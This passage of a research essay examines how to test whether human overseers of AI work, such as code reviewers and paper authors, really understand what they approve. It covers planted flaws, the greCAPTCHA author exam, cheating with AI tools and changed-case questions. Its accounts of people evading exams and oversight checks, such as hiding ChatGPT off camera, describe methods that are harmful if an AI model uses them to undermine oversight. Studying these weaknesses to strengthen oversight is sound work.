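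Their results support asking a reviewer to name the flaw instead of just saying that there is one. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, although the experts often disagreed about what the problem was.

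### Tells in half a test item

Research on language provides the clearest evidence that people who write test items leave unintended clues to the answers. Each item in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers created the items by taking a premise and writing one hypothesis of each kind. Since the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

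Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The workers often contradicted a premise by writing "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping. To write something true, they tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of a true hypothesis for two dogs running through a field.

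The classifier's score is a no-material baseline because the classifier was not given the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used the classifier to divide the test into easy items, which it got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best model they tested, which was given both sentences, scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy items might not solve the problem, because if test writers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign that a hypothesis was not a contradiction. The researchers suggest balancing such words across the three answers.

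Language models leave even stronger clues to the correct label than human writers do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the same instructions that the crowd workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate on the models' hypotheses and 72% accurate on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses was 88% accurate on GPT-4's, so clues learned from one source can work on another. Researchers are still looking for ways to stop models from relying on these clues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

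### Checking planted flaws for tells

An examiner can use the same idea to check a collection of planted flaws before relying on it.

1. Collect planted and natural flaws from similar programs, and confirm that each one really is a flaw.
2. Train a classifier on some of the flawed programs to tell planted from natural. Test it on programs from other projects, so that it can't succeed by recognising a project.
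3. Read its accuracy. With equal numbers of each kind, guessing gives 50%, and on 200 test programs luck alone will usually keep the result between 43% and 57%.
4. If the accuracy is higher, find out which features the classifier relies on. Unused variables are a tell. A shortage of missing-rule errors means that the planted flaws cover too little.
5. Give reviewers both kinds of flaw, mixed with correct code to reveal false alarms, and compare their hit rates.
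6. Among the planted flaws, compare the hit rate on those the classifier recognised with the hit rate on those it took for natural.

The last step is needed because a classifier may pick up tells that no reviewer uses. Suppose reviewers find 80% of planted flaws and 50% of natural ones. If they find 90% of the planted flaws that the classifier recognised and 55% of the planted flaws it missed, tells probably explain most of the gap. If they find 80% of both groups, the planted flaws are probably just easier to find.

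A classifier's failure to detect planted bugs is weaker evidence than its success, because a larger model may succeed where a small one fails. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise code that their contractors had tampered with, and found that small models struggled while larger ones did steadily better. They also compared bad code with good code, so a classifier could succeed by finding the bug itself rather than signs that someone had planted it. A test for those signs needs flawed code in both groups.

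### Activity and confidence

This check requires hundreds of planted flaws, so an employer might prefer to monitor reviewers' behavior instead. Dissanayake and colleagues tried this with their 36 programmers, recording keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Most of the measurements did not show who had fixed a hidden defect. Confidence did not show this either, because programmers were nearly as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

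Typing speed and cursor movement were about the same whether or not programmers fixed the defect. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect. Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness gave some indication of whether they had fixed it, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating.

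Halfway through the session, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although they still did extra checking in about 91% of cases. They had become better at choosing checks and interpreting the results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said the feedback made them suspect that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers who expect planted flaws may look harder than they would at work.

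### When the assistant finds the flaw

Some of these programmers left the checking to the coding agent. One asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. If the agent finds the planted flaw this way, the result measures the programmer and the agent together. That is fine if the employer wants to know whether the pair catches bugs and the same agent will be available at work, but it is poor evidence that the programmer understands the code.

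In OpenAI's study, contractors who received CriticGPT's comments in advance often kept or deleted them but less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contributed mainly by removing false claims. A test that counted only the bugs found would therefore give the contractors credit for CriticGPT's work but not for removing those claims.

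An assistant may also find a planted flaw through a giveaway that its user would never notice, particularly if a similar model planted it. Examiners can separate the overseer's contribution from the assistant's by testing each alone and both together. They can ask the overseer, before she sees the assistant's comments, for an input that makes the program go wrong, such as a charge and an equal refund. They can also show her the assistant's false alarms. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's study often rejected correct designs because they misapplied a rule of the programming language or invented a requirement. An overseer who understands the design should be able to explain why such an objection is wrong.

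## Researchers questioned on their own papers

A scientist who submits a paper is in much the same position as an engineer who approves an agent's code. An AI system may have done most of the work, and a polished text no longer shows that its named author could defend it. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) built an exam for this situation. An author uploads a manuscript, and an AI system writes questions about it and grades the answers. The name combines the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, with CAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots.

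### What the exam asks

The exam is meant to measure "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions. This includes an understanding of the content and the ability to justify the choices behind it. This capacity is close to the working standard for overseers, who must be able to tell whether a verdict is sound. An author can have it without using it, so a high score does not show that anyone checked the paper or that the paper is right.

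Authors also describe what they contributed, so the system does not question a programmer about a colleague's fieldwork. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then writes four families of questions and a grading scheme for each question. The first family is multiple choice, and the other three require written answers.

| Family | What the author has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Pick the version of a fact that matches the paper | Which scale had a reliability score of 0.82: autonomy, privacy, fairness or transparency? |
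| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper does not explain | Why show the scenarios in a fixed order instead of shuffling all six, and what does that cost? |
| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper uses but does not define | What does the Mann-Whitney test compare, what does it assume, and why does it matter here? |
| Failure mode | Name a realistic condition in which the method or finding would break down, and explain why | When might learners stop preferring the system's hints to a teacher's help? |

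The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol rule out several shortcuts. In multiple-choice questions, the right option must not stand out by its length or grammar, and the model must discard any question a specialist could answer without reading the paper. A background answer earns at most 70 of 100 points for the definition, and the other 30 are for connecting it to the paper. In failure-mode questions, saying that the sample is small earns nothing, because people can write that about almost any study.

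### How well the scores separated authors from strangers

Payan and colleagues tried the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, most of them PhD students. Each researcher took one exam on their own paper and another on a paper by strangers, which they had received the day before. For about half of them, the unfamiliar paper came from their own field. Each exam had eight questions, two from each family, and a 15-minute limit. Participants could consult the paper during the exam, and nobody told them beforehand what the exam was for.

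The researchers averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate the two groups of exams. It is the probability that a randomly chosen own-paper exam has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper exam, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups at all, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly. Here the AUC was 0.90, so the own-paper exam scored higher in roughly 865 of the 961 possible pairs.

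An AUC does not depend on a pass mark, but a journal using the exam would have to choose one. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so the exam would wrongly flag about one in five authors as non-authors.

The four families contributed very unequally to this result, as the average scores show.

| Family | Own paper | Unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 85.5 | 71.0 |
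| Unstated rationale | 36.8 | 14.5 |
| Background knowledge | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Failure mode | 34.5 | 5.7 |

Some of the difference reflects effort or time. Participants left 23% of the questions about unfamiliar papers unanswered, compared with 6% of those about their own, and each unanswered question scored zero. But participants still did clearly better on their own papers in all three written families when only answered questions were counted.

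### Answers found by search

The multiple-choice questions barely separated authors from strangers. Their AUC was 0.595, and leaving them out raised the AUC of the whole exam from 0.90 to 0.934. Several participants explained that they could find the answers by searching the paper with control-F. Someone who has never heard of the scales in the example can search for "0.82" and read the name beside it.

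Participants answered 51 of the 62 multiple-choice questions about unfamiliar papers and got 44 of those right (86%). On their own papers, they answered 60 and got 53 right (88%). They did better on multiple-choice questions about their own papers almost entirely because they left fewer blank.

The precautions in the instructions don't stop a non-author from searching the paper for the answer. They remove tells like the ones in planted flaws, so that nobody can spot the right option from the wording alone. They also require that the fact appear only once in the paper, so that a non-author can't find it in a second place such as the abstract, but a text search can still find the single mention.

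Taking the paper away would stop researchers from searching it for answers, but the questions would then test memory, and a researcher can understand a study without remembering which scale scored 0.82. One participant also defended searching, arguing that knowing where to look is a sign of familiarity. Payan and colleagues recommend dropping the multiple-choice questions.

A quiz on code has the same weakness if it asks where something is. If the quiz on the club's billing function asked which line skips cancelled charges, the engineer could search for "cancelled". She would find it harder to look up what the function returns after a charge and an equal refund, because the answer isn't written on any line. She would have to trace the code or run it, and either might show her the mistake.

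### Two participants who prepared

Twelve participants thought it would be hard to prepare for the exam without having written the paper. One master's student had tried this by asking an AI system to walk them through the whole of an unfamiliar paper. They scored 1.3 on that paper and 51 on their own.

The score of 1.3 is suspiciously low, so it is weak evidence that an AI summary does not get anyone through the exam. A single correct multiple-choice answer was worth 12.5 points, so the student must have got both of those questions wrong or left them blank, although most people who attempted such questions got them right. The student may have run out of time or given up, and a more determined person might get further with the same preparation.

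A PhD student spent five minutes on an unfamiliar paper relevant to their research area and scored 50.6, almost as much as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. They averaged 76 on the failure-mode questions about the unfamiliar paper, compared with 45 on those about their own. This student earned more than two-fifths of all the points that the 31 participants collected on failure-mode questions about unfamiliar papers.

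If a journal used the exam to check who had written a paper, this student would be a false pass. But they may well have understood the paper after five minutes because they already knew the subject, and in that case the exam correctly measured their capacity to verify. Prior knowledge also helped a professor, who with no preparation scored 55 on the background questions about a medical physics paper, using what they remembered from their undergraduate years.

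Payan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores between people given an unfamiliar paper from their own field and people given one from a distant field. They think this suggests that the exam measures knowledge of the particular paper and is not just a "field detector". That may be true, but the groups were small. People reading within their field scored about three points higher on average, and the data are compatible with an advantage of nearly 13 points, which would be more than half of the score gap between own and unfamiliar papers.

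### Authors who did badly on their own work

Participants averaged only 49.7 on questions about their own research, and three of them, all junior, scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Some of the low scores seem to reflect real gaps in understanding. One PhD student scored 0 on the background questions and acknowledged not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with. Another scored 17.5 and explained that people in their field use certain statistical methods because they know they have to, without always understanding why. Both apparently could not verify part of the paper they had written.

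In other cases the exam was probably at fault. One author, who scored 22.9 overall, protested that the grading scheme had rejected their account of something they had invented. Three participants got questions about decisions a co-author had made. Three ran out of time on their own papers and averaged 10.4. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of the grading. A postdoc who scored 8.4 on an unfamiliar paper close to their own work suspected the paper had serious flaws, then began to doubt their own competence instead. That effect is worrying in a test of oversight, because an overseer's job is to object when something looks wrong.

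These cases also show that the AUC does not measure understanding. Payan and colleagues knew who had written each paper, but they had no independent record of who understood it. So it counts as an error if the exam flags an author who does not understand their own statistics or passes a well-informed stranger.

This matters more for overseers than for authors, because an overseer usually did not make the work under review. An employer needs to distinguish reviewers who have studied the code properly from those who have skimmed it, not the people who wrote it from everyone else. Very few participants in this study had studied their unfamiliar paper properly. Nine had not looked at it before the session, and the median preparation time was five minutes. The person who prepared longest, a master's student in machine learning who spent an hour on an astrophysics paper, was one of the three who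 did better on the unfamiliar paper than on their own. One case proves little, but it is what one would hope for if study leads to understanding.

The study also cannot show how well the exam would work against people trying to beat it. Nobody trained the participants to game it or offered them money for doing so. They received $30 for their time, did not know the exam's purpose and had nothing to lose by failing. An author whose publication depended on the result would have far more reason to look for shortcuts, and could practise on questions from the same AI model because the researchers have published the instructions they gave it.

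### Reading tests taken without the passage

Everyone in this study had the paper in front of them, and Payan and colleagues did not measure how well the questions could be answered without it. It is therefore unclear how well their model followed the instruction to discard questions that a specialist could answer unaided. Research on school and college tests suggests that even professionals find it difficult to write questions that depend on the material.

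In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, without the accompanying passages. The students still scored well above chance. Those who did well without the passages tended to have high scores on the verbal part of the real SAT, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. The researchers concluded that the task largely measured things unrelated to reading comprehension.

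Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disputed this conclusion, and Katz's group defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. A fair objection to the conclusion is that a student who could have guessed an answer without the passage may still have worked it out from the passage when given one. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, also examined how several questions about one passage provide context for each other, which helps people guess. The eight questions in a greCAPTCHA exam could help people guess in the same way, because they all concern one paper.

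The revised SAT had the same problem. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested a new version before its launch. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high school juniors and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the test normally. The juniors beat chance but scored lower than the students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of the revised test's items to be flawed.

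A college may not mind much that some students can guess the answers without a passage. If those students also have strong verbal skills, the test can still rank applicants sensibly. An employer checking an overseer has a bigger problem, because it wants to know whether she understands this particular verdict, not how able she is in general. Measuring the baseline for each question would help, because the examiner could then drop any question that most experienced people get right without seeing the change.

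### Answers supplied by an AI during the test

Better questions do not help if the examinee can pass them on to an AI system. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave a take-home midterm in his welfare economics course for the first time. Whitford (2026) reports in *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat* that quite a few students were anxious about sitting in a classroom after a gunman killed two students at the university the previous December. The exam was closed-book, so students were supposed to work without outside help.

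Pascual (2026) reports in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* that Serrano changed some assumptions of the models he had taught and asked students to show whether certain statements were true or false under the new ones. In principle this was a very good test of understanding, because students had to work out what followed from the new assumptions and could not find the answers in their notes.

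The class averaged 96 out of 100, and 40 of the 86 students got full marks. Averages usually range from 65 to 80, according to Gioino (2026) in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots*, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) describes two further signs of cheating. One question had a simple, direct proof, but many students gave the same convoluted proof by contradiction that ChatGPT produced. Some students who often studied together also handed in identical exams, so some of the help may have come from classmates.

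Serrano then replaced the planned take-home final with a three-hour exam in person. The average was 48.6, and 19 students failed.

The two averages do not describe the same group, because only 59 students sat the final. Reports differ on what happened to the other 27. Gioino, Svrluga (2026) in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*, and others write that they all dropped the course. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, which draws on Whitford's article, gives a more detailed count, with 18 dropping the course and nine not turning up for the final. Twenty-two of the 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

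Their absence cannot explain the fall. Even if all 27 scored 100 on the midterm, the other 59 must have averaged about 94 for the class average to be 96, so those 59 dropped by about 45 points or more on the final. If all 27 had taken the final and scored 100, the class average would still have been just under 65, lower than in any previous year. Many of those who left had perfect scores on the midterm, which Serrano distrusted, so their absence more likely raised the final average than lowered it.

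Cheating may not explain the whole 45-point drop. Students had practically unlimited time for the midterm but three hours for the final, and some may still have been anxious in a classroom. Earlier averages are also not a reliable guide to what this group could do unaided, because Serrano had never had more than 30 students in this course and suspects that the promise of take-home exams attracted many of the 86. Still, most students' scores fell by more than 30 points, and The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes three students who went from 100 to 0. TechSpot mentions two whose scores barely changed, one going from 95.5 to 95 and the other from 55 to 59.

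Serrano told Pascual that at least 50 students had cheated. Brown was still investigating in July, and a fall in a student's score does not prove that the student cheated. But the student with 55 probably understood more than many classmates with 100. Even without identifying the cheats, an examiner can conclude that the midterm scores were worthless as evidence of understanding.

Relying on AI may also reduce what people learn. A study described in The Decoder followed more than 26,000 school students in central China for 30 months. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. If AI use caused both changes, it raised homework marks while reducing understanding.

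The written questions in greCAPTCHA would probably hold up no better than Serrano's midterm if examinees could use an AI system, since an AI system writes both the questions and the grading schemes. Payan and colleagues therefore intend the exam for supervised conditions, but they suggest that authors could also take it at home under certified monitoring. A case in Mexico is a reason for caution about the home option. eWeek's *Mexico's Top University Cancels 3,000 Exam Scores Over Suspected AI Cheating* reports that the university UNAM put its entrance exam online in 2026 and annulled about 3,000 of more than 158,000 results, suspecting a mix of AI tools and older ways of cheating. Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico’s top university* mentions advice on TikTok to run ChatGPT on a second monitor, outside the camera's view. A supervised room is safer,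 but Svrluga notes that students can now buy glasses and calculators with built-in cameras and AI.

Overseers usually take their tests in much less controlled conditions than these. The engineer answers her quiz at her own desk with the coding agent already open, and she can paste in a question in a few seconds. Like Serrano, her employer could retest some of the people who passed, this time in a supervised room with the code but without the agent. A comparison group should take both tests under supervision, because scores may also drop when people forget the code or get harder questions. If the other overseers' scores drop much further than this group's, the agent was probably supplying many of their answers.

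## Correct definitions without the ability to apply them

An engineer tested in a supervised room can't consult the coding agent, but she can still give an explanation she memorised from it beforehand. An explain-back test is easy to beat this way because the examiner assumes that anyone who can put a reason into new words can also use it. Doctors and nurses make the same assumption in teach-back, where they ask patients to repeat medical instructions in their own words.

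An overseer who can't say why a verdict holds probably doesn't understand it, but being able to say why doesn't prove understanding. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from physics teaching.

### Physics students who could state the law

According to Newton's third law, two objects that push on each other exert equal forces in opposite directions. In *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, Hestenes (1998) reported that nearly 80% of students in a typical university course could state this law at the start, but less than 15% fully understood it at the end. For example, many students firmly believe that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force.

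The 15% comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer introduced in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). Its 29 questions mostly avoid technical language, and the wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold. Students at Arizona State University averaged 52% before a conventional course and only 63% after it, and a Harvard class averaged 77% after its course, although most physics professors had at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative. Hestenes and colleagues treat about 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms.

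The two figures for the third law come from tasks of different difficulty, since a student can state the law in one sentence but the Inventory has four questions on it. However, Inventory scores can also overstate understanding. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices and found that right answers for wrong reasons were fairly common. The researchers therefore regard any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands.

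Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics, and only two understood why things float. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, but did not know that the force arises because pressure increases with depth. These students might well have passed an explain-back test on the principle.

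Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, was satisfied with his teaching until he gave the test's predecessor to his own class. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or as they actually thought. *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007) describes how he then put two questions about electric circuits on a 1991 midterm exam. The conventional question asked for a current and a voltage, which students could find by setting up and solving two equations. The conceptual question showed three identical bulbs in series and a switch that lets the current bypass the third, and asked what changes when the switch closes. The third bulb goes out and the other two get brighter, because the battery now drives current through two bulbs instead of three.

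Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the conventional question and 4.9 on the conceptual one, which most physicists would consider easier. The conceptual score was more than three points lower for 39% of students and more than three points higher for only 9%. Some students got full marks on the conventional question, which asked for a calculation, and zero on the conceptual one, which asked about bulbs. More than 40% of the class wrongly thought that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery.

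Mazur's conventional question tested calculation rather than explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about explain-back tests, but it does show how well someone can do with a memorised procedure. Mazur later had students argue about short conceptual questions with their neighbours during lectures. The class average on the Inventory, taken after two months of teaching, rose from 78% in 1990 to 85% in 1991 and 92% in 1997. He also reused his 1985 final exam in 1991, and the average rose from 62.7 to 69.4. These were different groups of students, but understanding the concepts seems to have helped students calculate much more than learning to calculate had helped them understand the concepts.

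### When a definition counts as proof

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

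Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a way of labeling every possible example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they hold the correct interpretation. This guarantee covers only the interpretations that people hold. An AI system may have a different one, in which case it can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding. A test made for people is valid for a machine if the machine misunderstands only in ways that people do.

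"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. It asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The table shows how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

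| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

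*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions too and that the study had no human comparison group. It also halves all three columns of published rates on the grounds that they are doubled. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, reported as 0.55, so that guessing would correspond to 1.

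The lack of a comparison group of people who understood the concepts is the more serious problem, because some tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a model might have to build a game with a particular equilibrium and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 failed all of its generation tasks in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none in psychology. People who understood the concepts would surely have made some mistakes too.

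The physics results also undermine the choice of keystone. If graduate students can state Archimedes' principle without understanding it, stating a principle is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a real keystone may need several questions, and found that adding classification questions to the definition improved the models' later performance only modestly. Their general argument still holds, and it applies to overseers who get their explanations from an AI system. An examiner used to testing unaided people expects a confused reviewer to give an unclear explanation, but a reviewer who repeats an AI system's fluent explanation can be badly confused without sounding it.

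### Results from 2026

Newer models still sometimes state a rule correctly and then fail to use it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles. They were then asked to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models managed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

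Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of the five tasks 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. But Beger and colleagues also found that models often contradicted their own rule after stating it correctly, which the arithmetic does not explain. They mostly ran the models with little time for reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

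*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a similar mistake by models working in invented worlds with different laws of nature. The models tested in July 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Typically, a model that went wrong had named the new law correctly but then calculated the answer with ordinary physics.

The strongest models make this kind of mistake much less often. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took problems that a model could solve and altered them so that the usual method no longer worked. In August 2026, the weakest of nine model set-ups failed 36% of the altered problems, and the strongest failed 3%. Several models gave exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted from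 the usual method.

Models can also apply physics to questions they have never seen. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished test on relative motion because the older inventories are probably in the training data. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, or about 85% with its reasoning mode on. First-year physics students had averaged 62%.

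The models made different mistakes from the students, as Mancoridis and colleagues would expect. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 got one question wrong in all 30 attempts, although 84% of students had answered it correctly. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings, so they are little evidence of how well the models understood the physics. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages to argue that models do abstract by meaning, but agrees that many benchmarks do not establish what their scores are supposed to show.

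The measured gap between recalling a constraint and following it can depend heavily on the judge. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports how often a model under pressure in a long conversation broke a constraint it could still recall. In April 2026, the rate for GPT-5.4 was 7.9% with a Claude Opus model as the judge and 42.1% with GPT-5.4 judging itself.

### If the dropouts had all been in one arm

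Suppose an AI system reads a drug trial report and tells an overseer that the drug works. Researchers had randomly assigned 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo, and ten patients dropped out of each group. Of the 90 who finished in each group, 63 recovered on the drug (70%) and 45 on the placebo (50%).

When the examiner asks why the verdict is sound, the overseer answers that random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so the drug is the most likely reason they later differed. She adds that few patients dropped out and that the dropouts were evenly split between the groups. This is a good explanation, but she could have taken all of it from the AI system's summary.

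The examiner then changes one fact. All 20 dropouts were in the drug arm, so 80 patients finished there, and 56 of them recovered. In the placebo arm, all 100 finished and 50 recovered. The recovery rates among those who finished are still 70% and 50%. The examiner asks whether the verdict is still sound.

An overseer who has only memorised the explanation may well say yes, because the researchers assigned patients at random. But random assignment balanced only the patients who started the trial, and the 20 may have left because the drug made them ill or did not help. One cautious approach is to count every dropout as a patient who did not recover. In the original trial, that gives 63 recoveries against 45, a gap that chance would rarely produce with this many patients. In the changed trial, it gives 56 against 50, which could easily be luck.

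An overseer who understands the verdict would say that it no longer follows and ask why the 20 left. If they left because they were already well, the count would be 76 against 50, and the drug would look even better.

This is a changed-case question, in which the examiner alters a fact behind the verdict and asks what follows. The AI system has already written an explanation for the one original verdict, but an examiner can change the case in many ways. If the verdict rests on eight facts and each could change in three ways, there are 24 single changes and 252 combinations of two. The most useful changes are those where the memorised reason leads to a definite wrong answer, as it does here with random assignment.

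Teachers have used a similar method to find out whether students learn from their neighbours or just copy them. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* describes an earlier study that used pairs of questions that tested the same concept and required similar reasoning but had different stories. The results strongly supported the view that students had learned something from the discussion.

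Marking these answers takes care, especially if an AI system does it. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 sometimes accepted a definition from which researchers had removed an essential part. One definition of a standby system omitted the fact that it takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 supplied the missing part in its own reasoning and marked the definition correct. A marker like this could pass an overseer who never mentioned random assignment. AI markers can also be inconsistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 explained an error well in one proof but overlooked the same kind of error in another.

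### Rehearsing the variants

People can memorise answers to changed cases too. Hestenes and colleagues warned in 1992 that students could learn the Inventory's answers by heart, and the website PhysPort now lets only teaching staff download it. Hestenes was not very worried about teaching to the test, because rote learning of this kind has a half-life of a few days. Students tested at the end of term may have forgotten the answers by then, but an overseer may take her test within an hour of reading them.

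Suppose an examiner has a stock of 50 changed cases about drug trials, asks three at random and requires two right answers. An overseer who has rehearsed 40 of the 50, and gets every other case wrong, passes about 90% of the time. If she has to get all three right, she still passes about half the time. The examiner can use an AI system to write 50 cases with model answers in minutes, and the overseer can do the same to prepare. She could rehearse for an oral test in the same way.

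She may not need to learn the cases one by one. Drug trials tend to go wrong in familiar ways, so she could learn a stock reply for each, such as "uneven dropouts make the result unreliable". The examiner can catch this by changing a trial in ways that should not affect the verdict. Suppose only two patients dropped out, both from the drug arm, and 69 of the remaining 98 recovered, against 50 of 100 on the placebo. Even if neither dropout recovered, the drug arm would have 69 recoveries out of 100, and the verdict would stand. If she gives the stock reply, she gets this case wrong. To get both this case and one where dropouts do change the verdict right, without having seen either before, she has to work out how much the missing patients could change the result. By then she has learned a good part of what the test was supposed to measure.

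## Predicting an AI system's answer from habit, prior knowledge or a leaked label

In a prediction test, the overseer forecasts what the AI system will answer, instead of saying what follows when an examiner changes the facts of a case. She scores a point for matching the system's answer, even if it is wrong. The idea is that someone who understands how a system reaches its answers can predict them, including the mistakes.

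Researchers mostly use prediction tests to judge explanations rather than people. They measure how well an examinee predicts the AI's answers with an explanation and without one, and credit the explanation with the difference:

*gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

Suppose an AI system sorts short biographies by occupation, and an examinee has to predict its label for 100 of them. She gets 70 right before reading about how the system works, and 74 right afterward on another 100 of similar difficulty. Her score rose by 4 points, and she could already get the other 70. An employer with a pass mark of 70 would have passed her before she knew anything about the system.

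### Solving the task instead of predicting the system

The easiest way to predict a good AI system's answers is to work out the right answers. If the system labels 90% of biographies with the correct occupation, an examinee who ignores the system and names each person's true occupation will match it 90% of the time.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to remove this advantage. The examinees were language models, which researchers often use in place of people because human studies are slow and expensive. The models had to predict the labels that smaller AI classifiers had given to biographies, film reviews and other short texts. For each round, the researchers chose 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly, and tested the examinees on 20 of them. An examinee that always gives the true label should score about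 50% on such a sample. To do better, it has to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

The examinees scored above 70% on several datasets without having seen the classifier label a single text. They had only the text in question, a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. In a set of 100 texts, 50 of the classifier's labels were correct and 50 were mistakes, so a score of 70% means that the examinees matched at least 20 of the 50 mistakes (40%), even if they matched every correct label.

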